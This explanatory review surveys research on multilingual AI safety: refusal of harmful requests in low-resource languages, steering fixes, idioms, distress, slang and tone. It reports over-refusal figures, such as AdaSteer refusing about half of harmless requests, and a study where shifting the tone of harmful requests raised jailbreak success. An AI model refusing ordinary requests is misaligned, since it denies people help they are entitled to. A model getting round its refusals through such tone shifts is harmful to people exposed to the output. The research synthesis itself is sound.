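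| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% |

The team then built a harmfulness direction from only the ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in the others. Separation stayed above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance in all, including some where the model refused less than a quarter of harmful requests.

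Scores can separate harmful requests from harmless ones even when the model fails to refuse the harmful ones, because separation depends only on the order of the scores, while refusal seems to depend on their level. Suppose that a model refuses any request that scores above 5. If harmful requests in some language score 4 and harmless ones score 2, the scores still separate the two kinds, but the model answers both.

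| | Harmless requests score | Harmful requests score | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1, 2, 3 | 6, 7, 8 | 3 of 3 |
| Swahili | 0, 1, 2 | 3, 4, 6 | 1 of 3 |

In both languages, every harmful request scores higher than every harmless one. But the Swahili scores are lower, and two of the three harmful Swahili requests fall below the threshold at which the model starts refusing. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 would make the model refuse all three without refusing any harmless Swahili request. In English, the same change would make it refuse the harmless request that scores 3, so each language needs its own threshold.

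Real models have no such exact threshold, but Aziz and colleagues found that harmful requests scored lower on average in low-resource languages. When they strengthened the harmfulness direction in the models' activity, the models refused more often in these languages, though the researchers had to strengthen it more than in high-resource languages. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that changing the signal changes the behaviour.

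### Resetting the threshold

The team used this finding to build a fix that doesn't require retraining the model. A classifier reads the model's activity using ten directions learned from high-resource languages. The researchers set its threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language. When the classifier flags a request, the software strengthens the harmfulness direction, which makes the model more likely to refuse.

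They compared it with two earlier methods, CAST and AdaSteer, using the same examples. *Selectivity* is the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of harmless ones refused, so a model can't score well by refusing everything.

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified models | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 |
| Aziz and colleagues' repair | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |
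| CAST | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |

The fairest comparison is with the unmodified models, since CAST did no better than they did and AdaSteer's 6.8 is unusually low. AdaSteer averaged about 29 with the training data its developers released. The repair gained about 20 points over the unmodified models, but the repaired models still answered a third of the harmful requests.

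In Gemma, 94% of the remaining failures were requests that the classifier had missed. In Qwen, the classifier had flagged 68% of its remaining failures and the software had strengthened the signal, but the model still didn't refuse. So the paper's title fits Qwen better than Gemma, where improving recognition would fix most of those failures.

However, the study counted garbled or irrelevant replies as failures to refuse, which weakens the evidence from Qwen. In Amharic, the classifier flagged 84% of harmful requests. Requests that were flagged but not refused made up 52% of all harmful requests, but some of the replies to them may have been nonsense.

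Two other results suggest that the models understood little. The team gave them multiple-choice questions in Amharic, Sinhala, Swahili and Yoruba to check that the repair did no damage. Scores hardly changed, but they were only 23% to 35% before the repair, and guessing among four options gives 25%. Unless something was wrong with the test, the models had little ability to lose. Qwen also refused harmful and harmless requests in Yoruba at similar rates, 43.5% and 39.8%.

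### Harm or just a dangerous topic?

A model that barely understands Amharic may have been able to separate harmful requests from harmless ones because the comparison was too easy. The harmful requests came from safety tests, while the harmless ones were everyday instructions on unrelated subjects. A model that recognized only the Amharic word for "bomb" or "steal" could tell most of them apart.

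Even in English, a harmfulness direction built this way partly measures the topic. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested five open models on pairs of harmful and harmless requests about the same subject, such as adapting a malicious program for an attack and analysing it in an authorised investigation. Separation fell from at least 0.996 on the broad comparison to between 0.70 and 0.86 on the main set of 70 pairs. Thresholds carried over from the broad comparison flagged at least 94% of the harmful requests, but also 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

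Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, ran a similar test across languages. Their harder comparison used XSTest, which contains both harmful requests and harmless questions that sound harmful. They trained a classifier on the model's activity for English requests and applied it unchanged to nine other languages. The table shows the separation between harmful and harmless requests in Qwen2.5-7B for some of those languages.

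| Language | Against unrelated harmless requests | Against similar-sounding harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

Accuracy in Amharic is almost perfect on the easy comparison and close to chance on the hard one. A second model, Aya Expanse, gave much the same results. This undermines the claim that models recognize harm just as well in low-resource languages, at least for requests where the wording alone doesn't show whether they are harmful.

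Translation may account for part of the drop. Many harmless questions that sound harmful depend on an English double meaning, as in "How do I kill a process on my computer?" If the software picks a word for "kill" that applies only to living things, the question may become harmful or make no sense. Balani and Panda checked quality by translating the requests back into English and comparing the spelling with the originals, but a wrong word for "kill" could easily come back as "kill". Their comparison between languages is better evidence that translation isn't the only cause. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese did equally well on the check, but separation fell by 0.21 in Telugu and by no more than 0.04 in the other two. How finely the tokenizer splits words explains some of the remaining difference.

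The test also can't rule out that Qwen uses a different signal to distinguish these requests in Amharic than it does in English. Balani and Panda never trained a classifier on Amharic, so they measured only whether the English distinction carries over.

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that models hold much unused knowledge of harm. When researchers set internal monitors to flag as many harmless requests as the model refused, the monitors caught no more harmful ones than the model refused. Aziz and colleagues' repair did better than the models' refusals with only slightly more false alarms, but the harmless requests in their test were easy.

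### How strongly do other languages connect to English?

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured how much of the English harm signal appears in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For each language, they subtracted the average activity for harmless text from the average for harmful requests, and calculated how much of the English difference the result contained:

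share retained = (English difference · other language's difference) / (English difference · English difference)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. If the English difference is (3, 4) and the Hausa difference is (2, −1), the share is (6 − 4) / (9 + 16) = 8%. The Hausa difference isn't tiny, but it points mostly in a different direction from the English one.

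| Language | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

Only Swahili in Llama retained more than 10%. These figures are for literal translations that native speakers had corrected. Localised versions written by the same speakers gave similar results. Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models represent the concepts but do not connect them to their safety mechanisms, though they describe their evidence as correlational.

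A small retained share doesn't by itself contradict Aziz and colleagues. The share is the gap between average harmful and harmless scores in one language, divided by the same gap in English. A gap 8% as large as the English one can still separate the requests perfectly if scores vary very little within each group. Such a small gap would also leave harmful requests far below the level at which refusal starts, as Aziz and colleagues propose.

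The negative figures, which mean that harmful requests scored lower on average than harmless text, are harder to reconcile with other results. Aziz and colleagues found separation well above chance for Amharic and Swahili in the same Llama and Qwen models, and Balani and Panda's easy comparison gave 0.991 for Swahili in Qwen. The choice of layer is unlikely to explain the difference for Qwen, since Aziz and colleagues used layer 15 and Oppong and colleagues used layer 16.

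The harmless texts are a more likely cause. Aziz and colleagues used the same requests in every language. Oppong and colleagues took their harmless English prompts from a safety dataset, their harmless Twi prompts from a collection of translated sentences, and those in the other languages from general instruction datasets. The difference they found between harmful and harmless Twi prompts therefore reflects the difference between safety questions and translated sentences, as well as harmfulness. This could hide a shared harm signal, so the 10% figure is probably too low.

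The same problem affects their finding that the differences for literal and localised requests point in nearly the same direction (a similarity of 0.95 to 0.996, where 1 is identical). They calculated both differences by subtracting the same harmless average, which would make the two look alike even if the models processed the requests quite differently.

One example meant to show a model understanding a request without refusing it is also unclear. The main text describes Mistral's Swahili answer as coherent and based on a clear understanding of the request, but the note beneath the example says the model had only limited understanding.

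*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* avoids mismatched texts by translating one set of requests into every language. In Qwen2.5-14B, a measure of how distinctly harmful and harmless requests cluster fell from 0.356 in English to 0.169 in Belarusian, 0.085 in Yoruba, 0.065 in Tajik and 0.046 in Bashkir. (The scale runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the groups overlap.) This supports the explanation in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* that models fail to separate the two kinds of request well outside English. But all these figures come from layer 30, and the Bashkir signal most resembled the English one at layers 35 to 40. Looking only where the English signal is strongest may miss a signal in other layers.

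### A model built for the languages

The best evidence that a model can detect that a request is harmful and still answer it comes from languages the model was built to handle. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) studied Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and the major Indian languages, using 100 harmful requests, each paired with a similar harmless one, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

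The harm directions in English and the Indian languages were nearly the same (a similarity of 0.90), but the difference between harmful and harmless requests was smaller in the Indian languages, with a length of 22 to 25 compared with 37.4 in English. By Oppong and colleagues' measure, the Indian languages would retain:

0.90 × 22 / 37.4 ≈ 53% to 0.90 × 25 / 37.4 ≈ 60%

That is far more than nearly all their African results, and Kompella and Mahajan's harmless requests were harder to tell from the harmful ones.

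The activity that accompanied refusals appeared in later layers and had almost nothing in common with the harm direction. So a model can have a harm signal in its middle layers without refusing. When the researchers strengthened that signal at every step of writing an answer, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4% of harmless ones.

Sarvam reasons before it answers, and 90% to 95% of that reasoning was in Latin letters even when the request was in an Indian language. If it reasons largely in English, its English safety training is more likely to apply, so Sarvam may be a favourable case. Qwen2.5-7B has no reasoning step that could help it with Amharic.

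### Safety signals mixed with language

A harm signal may also be hard to adjust without affecting how the model represents the request's language. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activity into thousands of simpler patterns, or features. They looked for features that predicted harmful answers and features that identified the language of a request. In the late layers of Llama and Qwen, the two kinds often pointed in similar directions, with an average similarity of 0.30 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen. In Gemma, the average was about 0.1.

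This overlap mattered when the researchers suppressed the features linked to harmful answers in Hindi. All three models gave fewer harmful answers, but Llama and Qwen also drifted out of Hindi much more often. Only 76% and 79% of their answers were fully fluent, compared with 95% for Gemma.

These are the same three models that Aziz and colleagues tested, and Gemma also refused most reliably in low-resource languages. Representing harm separately from language may help a model apply its safety training more widely. But with only three models, this could be a coincidence, or Gemma may simply be proficient in more languages. The researchers also used ready-made features for Gemma but trained their own for Llama and Qwen, so the tools may account for some of the difference.

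The study doesn't contradict Aziz and colleagues, because its labels describe the model's answer rather than the request. Its "harm features" may therefore reflect what the model is about to do more than what it has recognised. Its eight languages also include none of Aziz and colleagues' six low-resource languages.

### Which models fail to act?

Sarvam seems to detect harm in Indian languages and answer anyway. Qwen probably detects a dangerous topic in Amharic, but there is little evidence that it identifies what the user is asking for. The topic may be enough to recognize a blatantly harmful request, and a lower refusal threshold would help in those cases. It would help less with requests whose harm depends on exact wording, and it might block many innocent questions that use the same vocabulary.

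Most of the requests in these studies were machine translations, so the results may not hold for what people actually write. Aziz and colleagues did test harmful requests that native speakers had written or edited in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. The unmodified models refused 6% to 16% of them, and the repair raised this to between 60% and 89%. The classifier missed about 5%, so most of the remaining failures in Qwen and Llama were again requests it had flagged.

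All the models here are open and fairly small, the largest having about 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Larger models may more often see the harm and answer anyway, because they are more likely to understand the request. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, the small models identified the aim of fewer than half of the harmful requests in each of four lower-resource languages, while the other models identified most of them. But only the developers of commercial models can check those models, because outsiders can't record their internal activity.

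## Do models understand idioms and euphemisms about harm?

Idioms are easy to misread, so a model that acts on every danger it recognises can still fail the people who use them. A model that takes "I could murder a curry" literally mistakes hunger for danger. It may also congratulate someone on becoming independent when they write "I won't be a burden for much longer", although they may be considering suicide. In the Ramirez case, the misreading of *intoxicado* both raised a false alarm about a drug overdose and drew attention away from the bleeding in his brain.

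A model can also misread an idiom when the speaker means it literally. "My son is on thin ice" usually means that he is in trouble, but a parent beside a frozen lake could mean actual ice and need emergency advice.

### Idioms in 18 languages

*Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi et al., 2026) tests nine models on 2,278 idioms that native speakers collected in 18 languages and dialects. Each idiom appears in a sentence and in a short dialogue, and idioms that also make sense literally are tested in literal uses too. The model chooses between the figurative meaning, the literal meaning and two wrong answers, so guessing scores 25%. The paper sorts the languages into three tiers by digital presence and institutional support.

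| Model | Use of the idiom | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Figurative | 98.6% | 99.2% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Literal | 40.2% | 72.1% | 52.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Figurative | 97.0% | 97.2% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | Literal | 35.2% | 76.8% | 58.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Figurative | 96.9% | 96.2% | 76.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Literal | 43.8% | 71.7% | 53.3% |

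All three models nearly always recognise a figurative use in high-resource languages but do much worse when the speaker means the words literally. When the researchers removed the context and offered only the two correct meanings, Gemini preferred the figurative one by 79 percentage points. Mixtral, an older open model with almost no preference, did best on literal uses (64%) but was far worse than Gemini on figurative ones. A model like Gemini would probably understand "I could murder a curry", but it might give advice about discipline to the parent beside the lake.

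The test may exaggerate this weakness, because "What does the phrase mean?" invites the dictionary meaning of the idiom. But in nine of the languages, native speakers answered 94% of a sample correctly, compared with 81% for the best commercial model in each language.

The scores for individual languages are harder to compare, because some languages have few idioms that also make sense literally.

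| Language | Tier | Idioms with a literal use | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | High | 100% | 71.5% | 71.2% | 72.9% |
| Russian | High | 98% | 67.1% | 63.1% | 69.4% |
| Indonesian | Medium | 57% | 91.2% | 90.3% | 89.4% |
| Vietnamese | Medium | 0% | 98.5% | 97.0% | 98.5% |
| Kannada | Low | 100% | 87.8% | 88.7% | 81.3% |
| Kazakh | Low | 100% | 63.5% | 63.8% | 60.5% |
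| Minangkabau | Low | 49% | 85.9% | 73.2% | 48.7% |
| Yoruba | Low | 33% | 79.5% | 52.2% | 23.9% |

Vietnamese scores highest because its part of the test has no literal uses. Gemini's higher score in Yoruba than in Chinese probably has the same cause. Kannada and Kazakh are a fairer comparison, since both are low-resource and every idiom has a literal use, yet Gemini's scores differ by 24 points. The choice of model matters most in Yoruba, where Gemini got 80% right and Gemma did no better than guessing.

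Much of the trouble in low-resource languages comes from idioms the model doesn't know. When asked for an idiom's figurative meaning without any context, Gemma got 96% right in high-resource languages and 67% in low-resource ones. Its low-resource score rose to 91% when the researchers supplied the context and an English definition. But the definition nearly gives away the answer, so this doesn't show that Gemma could work out an unfamiliar idiom by itself. More conversation helped a little, raising the nine models' average score in low-resource languages from 47% for single sentences to 54% for dialogues.

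### Indirect expressions of distress

Psychiatrists use the term *idiom of distress* for a way of expressing suffering common in a particular culture. In Shona, one of Zimbabwe's main languages, *kufungisisa* means "thinking too much", and people use it for troubles that a doctor might diagnose as depression or anxiety. A chatbot may translate the word correctly but miss the distress, and offer tips for making decisions faster.

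A model that recognises distress still has to respond appropriately. *Beyond English and Evasion* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Gao, 2026) labels Chinese test requests by how a model should respond. The model should refuse requests for harmful information, direct people in distress towards help, and answer harmless questions that only sound dangerous. Of the 147 self-harm requests labelled so far, 40 call for refusal, 31 for directing the person to help and 76 for an ordinary answer. One person wrote the requests, so these proportions don't reflect what real users send. The separate label for distress matters because a test with only "safe" and "unsafe" labels would probably count a flat refusal to a suicidal person as safe.

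Models have struggled with hints of suicide even in English. In *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested eight models, all now out of date, on 1,308 texts that suggest suicidal thoughts without stating them. A language model wrote the texts from patterns of thinking that psychologists associate with suicide, and two people had to agree that each one contained suicidal thoughts. GPT-4 judged whether the replies were suitable. A suitable reply had to avoid making the person feel worse, offer more than general reassurance and encourage them to seek help from other people. Gemini 1.5 Pro replied suitably to 86% of the texts, GPT-4o mini to 59% and Llama-3.1-70B to 36%.

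The researchers conclude that models have trouble detecting implicit suicidal thoughts, but they scored only the models' replies, and a model could detect the danger and still reply badly. In a second run, they told the models that the person had existential concerns and asked them to respond carefully. Seven of the eight gave fewer harmful replies, but six also gave fewer suitable ones. If failing to detect the distress had been the main problem, the hint should have raised the share of suitable replies, though it was vague and didn't mention suicide.

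*Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (Ma, El Hachem and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it uses real calls, 383 of them, to Lebanon's national suicide prevention helpline. The callers spoke Levantine Arabic, which differs considerably from the standard written language. Operators recorded callers' answers to a standard set of questions about suicidal thoughts. The researchers classed a call as high-risk if the caller had thought of a method, intended to act or had a plan.

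Without extra training, AceGPT-70B, a model specialised in Arabic, found none of the 18 high-risk calls in the test set, while Llama-3.3-70B, reading English machine translations, found 11. After both were trained on other calls to the helpline, AceGPT found 12 and Llama found 16. This comparison changes both the model and the language, so the next table gives each trained model's results in both languages. Separation is measured as before (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

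| Trained model | High-risk calls found in Arabic | Found in English | Separation in Arabic | Separation in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5 of 18 | 9 of 18 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| AceGPT-8B | 6 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| AceGPT-70B | 12 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Four of the five models found more high-risk calls in English, even though the translation could only add errors to the transcripts. One of the four, Qwen2.5-14B, was worse at telling high-risk calls from the others in English, and found more of them only because it flagged calls more readily. The estimates are rough because all five models were tested on the same 18 high-risk calls.

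A chatbot would probably find this harder because it may have only a hint of suicidal thoughts, whereas the operators' questions get callers to talk about them openly. A chatbot that is unsure could also ask a plain question. The best models in the study were better at identifying high-risk calls than calls with milder suicidal thoughts. Ma and colleagues suggest that callers state a plan directly, whereas milder thoughts sound much like general distress. They didn't analyse the callers' wording, so we can't tell from their results whether idioms caused any of the misses.

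Smaller models can also misjudge how serious someone's distress is. In *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets*, Xu and Abdullah (2026) generated therapy conversations with 12 fictional patients in English, Mandarin, Hindi and Bengali. Models then read the conversations in pairs and decided which patient was more depressed. Leaving out ties, DeepSeek-R1-8B was right 98% of the time in English, 67% in Hindi and 63% in Bengali, where guessing would score about 50%. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell only from 95% in English to 92% in Bengali, so the Bengali conversations contained the information that the smaller model missed.

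The patients' descriptions were in English except for their nationality and language, so the conversations probably contain few local idioms of distress. None of these tests measured whether a model understands an expression such as *kufungisisa*.

### Chinese internet expressions

People also use indirect language to hide hostility. Many Chinese characters sound alike, so a writer can replace an offensive character with a harmless one, or with digits, and readers will still recognize the original.

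Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CIBuzzBench*, collected 3,001 Chinese internet expressions and labelled 427 of them harmful, meaning that people commonly use them to attack or demean someone. Six recent models labelled each expression without seeing it in a sentence. The paper reports an F1 score for each model:

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + errors)

For the harmful class, "correct" counts the harmful expressions the model caught, and "errors" counts both the harmful expressions it missed and the harmless ones it flagged. With English instructions, GPT-5.5 scored 60.7% for the harmful class and averaged 76.2% across the two classes, so its score for harmless expressions was about 91.8%. Both class scores depend on the same number of errors. With 3,001 expressions in total, GPT-5.5 must have made about 409 errors, missing 111 harmful expressions and flagging 298 harmless ones. The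 same calculation gives the other models' error rates, assuming they labelled every expression.

| Model | Harmful F1 | Harmful expressions missed | Harmless expressions flagged | All expressions misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.2% | 37% | 4% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.7% | 26% | 12% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 58.9% | 31% | 11% | 14% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 53.9% | 57% | 3% | 11% |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.9% | 52% | 6% | 12% |
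| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.5% | 56% | 6% | 13% |

The last column is a poor guide because a model that called everything harmless would misjudge only 14%. GPT-5.5 made more errors than Qwen3.7-Max but missed fewer than half as many harmful expressions. A platform might prefer GPT-5.5 to catch abuse, or Qwen3.7-Max to avoid silencing ordinary users. The Chinese models had no clear advantage.

Expressions based on sound, irony or euphemism caused the most errors. In one case, GPT-5.5 correctly explained that a harmless-looking expression was a curse on someone's family, but labelled it harmless when asked to classify it. A model may therefore be able to explain a harmful expression without treating it as harmful.

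Three people relabelled 400 expressions and did not always agree. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.69, where 1 is perfect. Many of these expressions can be friendly or hostile depending on who is speaking, so the results might differ in real conversations. GPT-5.5 drafted the labels before people checked them, which may have raised its own score.

### Local requests and local taboos

If idioms and slang cause so much trouble, we might expect models to do worse on requests that local people write than on translated ones. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) compared the two in Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. One set came from existing English tests, which were machine-translated and then corrected by people. Native speakers wrote a second set of safe and harmful requests about local topics. A third set used templates to ask for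 articles or instructions that encourage things people shouldn't do in a particular country, such as breaking a taboo. Every request also has an English version.

The scores below run from 0 to 100, and a higher score means the model is better at ranking harmful requests above safe ones. Each cell shows the English score, then the average for the seven other languages.

| Requests | LlamaGuard-3-8B | Qwen3Guard-8B | GPT-4o |
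|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | 93.9, 90.4 | 94.1, 90.6 | 94.9, 92.3 |
| Locally written | 97.3, 95.7 | 96.3, 95.3 | 98.9, 98.1 |
| About taboos | 56.7, 47.4 | 55.0, 45.9 | 65.2, 59.7 |

Most models did slightly better on locally written requests than on translated ones. The writers had to produce one safe and one harmful request for each topic, which may have made the two easy to tell apart. Requests from real users might be less clear. In each set, the models scored about 5 to 6 points lower on average in the other languages than in English.

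Even in English, models scored about 36 points lower on the taboo requests than on the translated ones, so language can't be the main cause. Models may not know the taboos, but part of the drop comes from how the score works. A model that guesses at random scores about 50 if half the requests are harmful, and about 20 if a fifth are. Annotators often disagreed about the taboo requests, for example about whether criticism of the Thai royal family is safe. The researchers labelled such cases "sensitive" and counted them as safe, which lowers the share of harmful requests and therefore the score. When models judged answers instead of requests, the researchers counted sensitive cases as harmful, and the drop was 21 points.

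Lack of local knowledge still seems to matter. When told to consider the country's norms, a model trained on a lot of Southeast Asian text scored 7 points higher in the local languages, but GPT-4o scored slightly lower.

### Words or acts?

Sabadin and colleagues argue that a message is harmful because of what it does, while moderation systems react to its wording. If they are right, flagging harmless slang and missing politely worded abuse have the same cause, and a system that looked for acts such as demanding money or isolating a child would work more evenly across languages.

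Some groups have reclaimed slurs used against them. Many gay people, for example, use "queer" with pride, although other people still use it as an insult. In an earlier English test, four moderation systems correctly allowed only about 18% to 40% of the harmless uses of reclaimed slurs. The same systems handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, so rude words alone don't explain the errors. Their training data probably included plenty of friendly swearing but few friendly uses of slurs.

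In their own test, Sabadin and colleagues also measured how well five systems could tell hateful sentences without slurs from similar but harmless ones. The table shows separation for the guard models and balanced accuracy for the keyword list and native speakers. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: hateful sentences caught and harmless sentences passed. A score of 0.5 on either measure is no better than chance.

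| Language | Keyword list | Qwen3Guard-8B | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Dutch | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| French | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

Across 11 languages, systems did reliably worse than native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where native speakers called 55% of the harmless sentences hateful, so people can evidently disagree about what a message does too.

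The paper goes too far in concluding that all five systems, including the two larger guard models, still rely largely on surface form. A system that reacted only to individual words should perform like the keyword list, which was close to chance everywhere. The larger guard models averaged 0.81 in nine languages, so they probably use much more than single words, even if they interpret text less well than people. The paper's conclusion fits the results for Arabic and Hindi in Latin letters much better, because there these models only slightly outperformed the keyword list.

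Judging the act can also require context beyond the message. A text asking a child not to tell their mother about a chat might come from a stranger, or from a sister planning a surprise. To tell which, a system would need the sender's identity and the earlier messages, but a chatbot often can't check who is typing. Sabadin and colleagues acknowledge that using this context means analysing more of people's private conversations.

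Nobody has tested the claim that acts are easier to recognise across languages than words. According to Sabadin and colleagues, the test sets needed to check it for grooming, coercion and scams don't exist. The claim is plausible for demands for money, which work much the same way everywhere, but less so for taboos, because whether encouraging something does harm can depend on the country. Recognising acts would also do little for a Shona speaker who tells a chatbot about *kufungisisa*. The message may be a request for help, but a model can recognise that only if it has learned how Shona speakers use the word.

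## Do politeness, dialect and mixed languages change the answer?

A speaker can also keep the meaning of a request and change only its politeness or its alphabet. Korean builds politeness into its grammar, so nearly every sentence ends in a form that shows how the speaker relates to the listener. Here is one question in the three speech levels most common today:

| Speech level | "Where is the pharmacy?" | Typical use |
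|---|---|---|
| *Hae* (casual) | *yakgugi eodiya?* | Family and close friends |
| *Haeyo* (everyday polite) | *yakgugi eodiyeyo?* | Most conversations |
| *Hapsyo* (formal polite) | *yakgugi eodiimnikka?* | First meetings, announcements |

A model should give the same directions to a pharmacy however politely the speaker asks. It should also choose a suitable level of politeness for its reply, because casual speech to a stranger is rude.

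In *LoCar*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026) tested how well 11 models control their speech level in Korean as in-car assistants. They told each model which level to use and marked a reply wrong if even one sentence used another. On average, the models got 85% of casual replies right, 65% of formal ones and 47% of everyday polite ones, and they often confused the formal and everyday polite forms. (The paper gives higher averages, including 55% for the everyday polite form, but they don't match its scores for individual models.) The five Korean-made models averaged 27% on the everyday polite form, compared with 64% for the other six. Koreans often mix the formal and everyday polite forms in one conversation, so some of these "errors" may be natural Korean.

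A wrong verb ending may annoy a driver, but it won't send them to the wrong place. The study also included harmful questions, and the models responded appropriately to 83% of those about navigation and 92% of those about the car. But the paper doesn't separate these scores by speech level, so it can't show whether politeness makes a model more likely to help with harmful questions.

No published test appears to compare how often models refuse the same request at different Korean or Japanese speech levels. *Politeness Stereotypes and Attack Vectors* (2023) comes closest, but it examined gender bias, using a small set of verbs. *The Honorific Effect* (2024) found that ChatGPT-3.5 wrote longer physics explanations when the user addressed it with a respectful Japanese title such as *-senpai*. Both studies used models that are now out of date. A new test would take fairly little work, since researchers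 could change the speech-level endings in existing Korean test requests and have native speakers check them.

### Does rudeness change the answer?

Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, tested five models in English, Hindi and Spanish with questions in five tones, from deferential to insulting. The questions either opened a new conversation or followed a polite or rude one. Software gave each of the 22,500 answers a quality score from 0 to 1, the average of eight measures such as clarity and readability. The table shows how much of the variation in scores each factor explained.

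| Language | Tone of the question | Tone of the earlier conversation |
|---|---|---|
| English | 7.8% (could be chance) | 11.1% |
| Hindi | 5.2% (could be chance) | 2.8% (could be chance) |
| Spanish | 24.5% | 3.0% (could be chance) |

These percentages make the effects look larger than they are. They describe variation among 75 averages per language, each covering 100 answers, and averaging removes most of the differences between individual answers. In Spanish, answers to blunt or challenging questions scored only 0.068 higher than answers to friendly ones. In English, answers scored 0.030 higher after a polite conversation than after a rude one.

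Some of the scoring tools, including the readability formula and the grammar checker, were also built for English, so the lower scores in Hindi and Spanish may partly reflect the tools. None of the eight measures checks whether an answer is true, so a fluent answer that gives the wrong dose could score well. The researchers excluded requests for harmful content, so their results don't show whether tone affects refusals.

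In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) found that changing the emotional or social tone of harmful requests raised the attack success rate in most of the 16 models they tested, by up to 57 percentage points. That figure appears to count a request as successful if at least one of 11 tones worked, and the rates for single tones were much lower.

### How patients describe their symptoms

Tone can also endanger honest people if it changes the medical advice they get. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed the wording of 208 patient cases but not the medical facts. They asked four models, including GPT-4, whether each patient should manage at home, see a clinician or get a resource such as a lab test. To account for random variation, they subtracted the changes they saw when they reran the original cases. The table shows the remaining changes,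 in percentage points, for the question about managing at home.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed to managing at home | Wrongly changed to managing at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic or slangy language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 (could be chance) | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

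The last column covers only cases where the researchers had a clinician's answer. Dramatic language caused the most harmful errors, with about six more patients in every hundred wrongly advised to stay at home. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports a 7% to 9% increase in advice to manage at home, but that range matches how often the advice changed in either direction.

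Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the models must have made fewer errors of the opposite kind, such as sending people to a clinic unnecessarily. A test that reported only accuracy would have missed the problem, even though wrongly staying at home is usually more dangerous for a patient than making an unnecessary trip.

The study is limited because a small Llama model both wrote the dramatic and uncertain versions and sorted the answers into categories. Real patients may write differently, and all four models are now old. Still, people seem less affected by such changes than models are. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that style and gender cues changed models' treatment recommendations more than clinicians'.

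*Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) found a similar problem in diagnosis. A Gemini model retold 1,000 medical exam cases in three voices: one clinical, one that dwelt on money and work, and one that used family, tradition and bodily metaphor. Twelve open models averaged 63.5% correct in the clinical voice, 54.6% in the second and 53.1% in the third. In one case, the clinical wording was "no hallucinations", and 8 of 11 models correctly chose Pick's disease, a form of dementia. In the third voice, the patient said, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", and 8 of the 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which is known for causing visual hallucinations.

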